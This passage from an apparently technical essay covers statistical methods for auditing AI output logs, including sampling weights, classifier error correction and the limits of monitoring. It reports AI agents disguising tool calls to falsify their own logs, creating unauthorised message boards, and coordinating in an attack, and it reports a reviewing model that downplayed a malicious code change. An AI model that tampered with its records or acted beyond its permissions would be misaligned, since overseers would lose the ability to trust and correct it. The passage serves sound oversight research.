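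Keeping only the worst case in each cluster may also be wrong for AI systems. A flood's peak height is a reasonable measure of its severity, and the lower readings around it add little. In the Hugging Face attack, however, agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. Scoring each agent separately and keeping the highest score would miss this, so the severity score should cover the whole cluster.

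The same concern applies to Williams and colleagues' error bars, which treat the sampled replies as independent. In their weekly data, misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation, but a forecast for a future month still has to allow for it.

### Auditing the outputs nobody flagged

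An outlier detector with unknown recall gives only the cases it happened to catch. To estimate the rest, reviewers can read all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each harmful case they find then counts for 1/π outputs, where π is the probability that the reviewers would read it:

estimated harmful cases = sum of 1/π over the harmful cases found

Suppose a log has 10 million outputs and the detector flags 10,000. Reviewers read all 10,000 and find 300 harmful ones. They also read a random 20,000 of the other 9,990,000 and find two more.

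| Part of the log | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Outputs each case stands for | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 499.5 | 999 |
| Whole log | 10,000,000 | 30,000 | 302 | | about 1,300 |

The detector's estimated recall is 300/1,300, or about 23%, so a developer who counted only flagged cases would have reported less than a quarter of the harmful outputs.

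The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two cases. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Multiplying these limits by 499.5 and adding the 300 known cases gives a range of about 420 to 3,900 harmful cases, so recall could be from 8% to 71%. If the sample had contained no harmful cases, the rule of three would still allow up to about 1,500 missed cases, or a recall as low as 17%.

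In this example, the detector doesn't improve the estimate of prevalence. A simple random sample of 30,000 outputs from the whole log would take as much reading and have a standard error of about 660 cases, compared with about 710 for the two-part audit. With the reading divided this way, the two-part audit is more precise only if recall is above one third. However, it gives reviewers 302 harmful cases to study, while the simple sample would contain about four.

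Reviewers can improve the audit by reading more of the outputs just below the detector's cutoff. Suppose that 600 of the 999 missed cases are among the 100,000 unflagged outputs with the highest outlier scores. If reviewers divide their 20,000 reviews optimally, they will read about 2,200 of those outputs and take the rest from the remaining 9.89 million, which lowers the standard error from about 710 cases to 500. Every output must still have some chance of selection, however low its score, or the audit will miss the harmful cases that look most ordinary.

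Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for rarer behaviour. They would oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. As with the importance sampling in the previous section, a single case with a large weight can dominate the result.

This weakness is serious for a tail fit. Suppose all 302 harmful cases have severity scores above the threshold, and the analyst fits a GPD, weighting each case by 1/π. The two missed cases then carry 77% of the total weight. The fit is about as precise as one from 3.4 equally weighted cases, which is far too few to estimate the shape parameter ξ. An audit that gives a usable estimate of prevalence can therefore be almost useless for correcting the shape of the tail. To learn whether recall falls with severity, reviewers would need dozens of missed cases at each severity level. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is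 a missed case, finding 100 missed cases of any severity would take about a million reviews.

The range of 420 to 3,900 also describes only this log. It holds even if the harmful cases are clustered, provided the reviewers draw individual outputs at random. If they draw whole conversations, they must calculate the error across conversations rather than outputs. A forecast for next year's log must also allow for clusters that happened not to occur this year.

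### Correcting for a classifier's errors

Developers often run a classifier over the whole log and have no time to review what it flags. If they know its recall R and its false-positive rate F from labelled tests, they can still estimate prevalence. Harmful outputs add Rp to the flagged share q, where p is the prevalence, and harmless ones add F(1 − p). Solving q = Rp + F(1 − p) for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

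p = (q − F) / (R − F)

In the example, the detector flagged 0.1% of outputs. Its recall was about 23.1%, and 9,700 of its flags were false, so F was about 0.097%. The formula gives (0.1% − 0.097%)/(23.1% − 0.097%), or 0.013%, which is again about 1,300 cases.

The result depends on the small difference between 0.1% and 0.097%. If the developer believed that F was 0.095%, the estimate would rise to about 2,200 cases. At 0.1% it would be zero, and at 0.102% it would be negative. The same errors hardly matter when harm is common. At a prevalence of 10%, changing F from 0.097% to 0.1% lowers the estimate only to 9.99%.

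It is hard to measure F precisely enough with labelled tests. With 20,000 harmless test outputs, the uncertainty in F alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 9,600 cases, seven times the estimate. Reducing that error to 20% of the estimate would take about 27 million labelled harmless outputs, more than the whole log contains. The two-part audit avoids this problem because reviewers read every flagged output and remove the false positives.

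The correction also requires a recall value that holds for the log being analyzed. A detector that catches nearly all harmful outputs with a planted trigger may catch few ordinary harmful outputs. If the true recall is half the assumed value, the estimated rate will be about half the true rate.

False positives also complicate OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with observed rates, because the same graders produce both. Suppose a grader wrongly labels 10 harmless replies per 100,000. If the forecast contains one true case per 100,000 and the real traffic contains five, the measured rates are 11 and 15, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of about 1.4 when it was off by a factor of 5 for the actual misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but note that they may be imperfect. Even a false-positive rate of 2 per 100,000 would matter for behaviours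 that occur at 2 or 5 cases per 100,000.

### What audits cannot fix

Reviewers make mistakes, and in a random sample those mistakes receive large weights. If reviewers wrongly call 1 harmless output in 10,000 harmful, a sample of 20,000 will contain two such errors on average. Both missed cases in the example could be errors of this kind, and the estimate should then be 300 instead of 1,300. A second, independent review of every harmful label takes little work when there are only two. Harmful cases that reviewers overlook are harder to correct, because someone has to reread the outputs labelled harmless to find them.

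Long agent logs make both problems worse. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had AI agents do most of the reading. One of these agents initially missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The reviewing model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries played down a malicious change to a private code repository.

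Sampling logs cannot reveal harm that the logs don't record, and agents can also falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately disguised tool calls by making one command appear in place of another. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they might not be able to detect successful tampering.

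Investigators can check how complete a log is if they have a second record. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check works only for activity that the second record captured, and some agents had also shared files elsewhere.

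Random samples are also unlikely to catch a single catastrophic output. If one of the 9,990,000 unflagged outputs in the example were catastrophic, a sample of 20,000 would have a 0.2% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues make the same point about a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would miss about 90% of the time.

For events this rare, reviewers may have to look for milder behaviour that comes before them. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack. An audit in June could have counted those boards, but only if someone had already decided they were worth counting.
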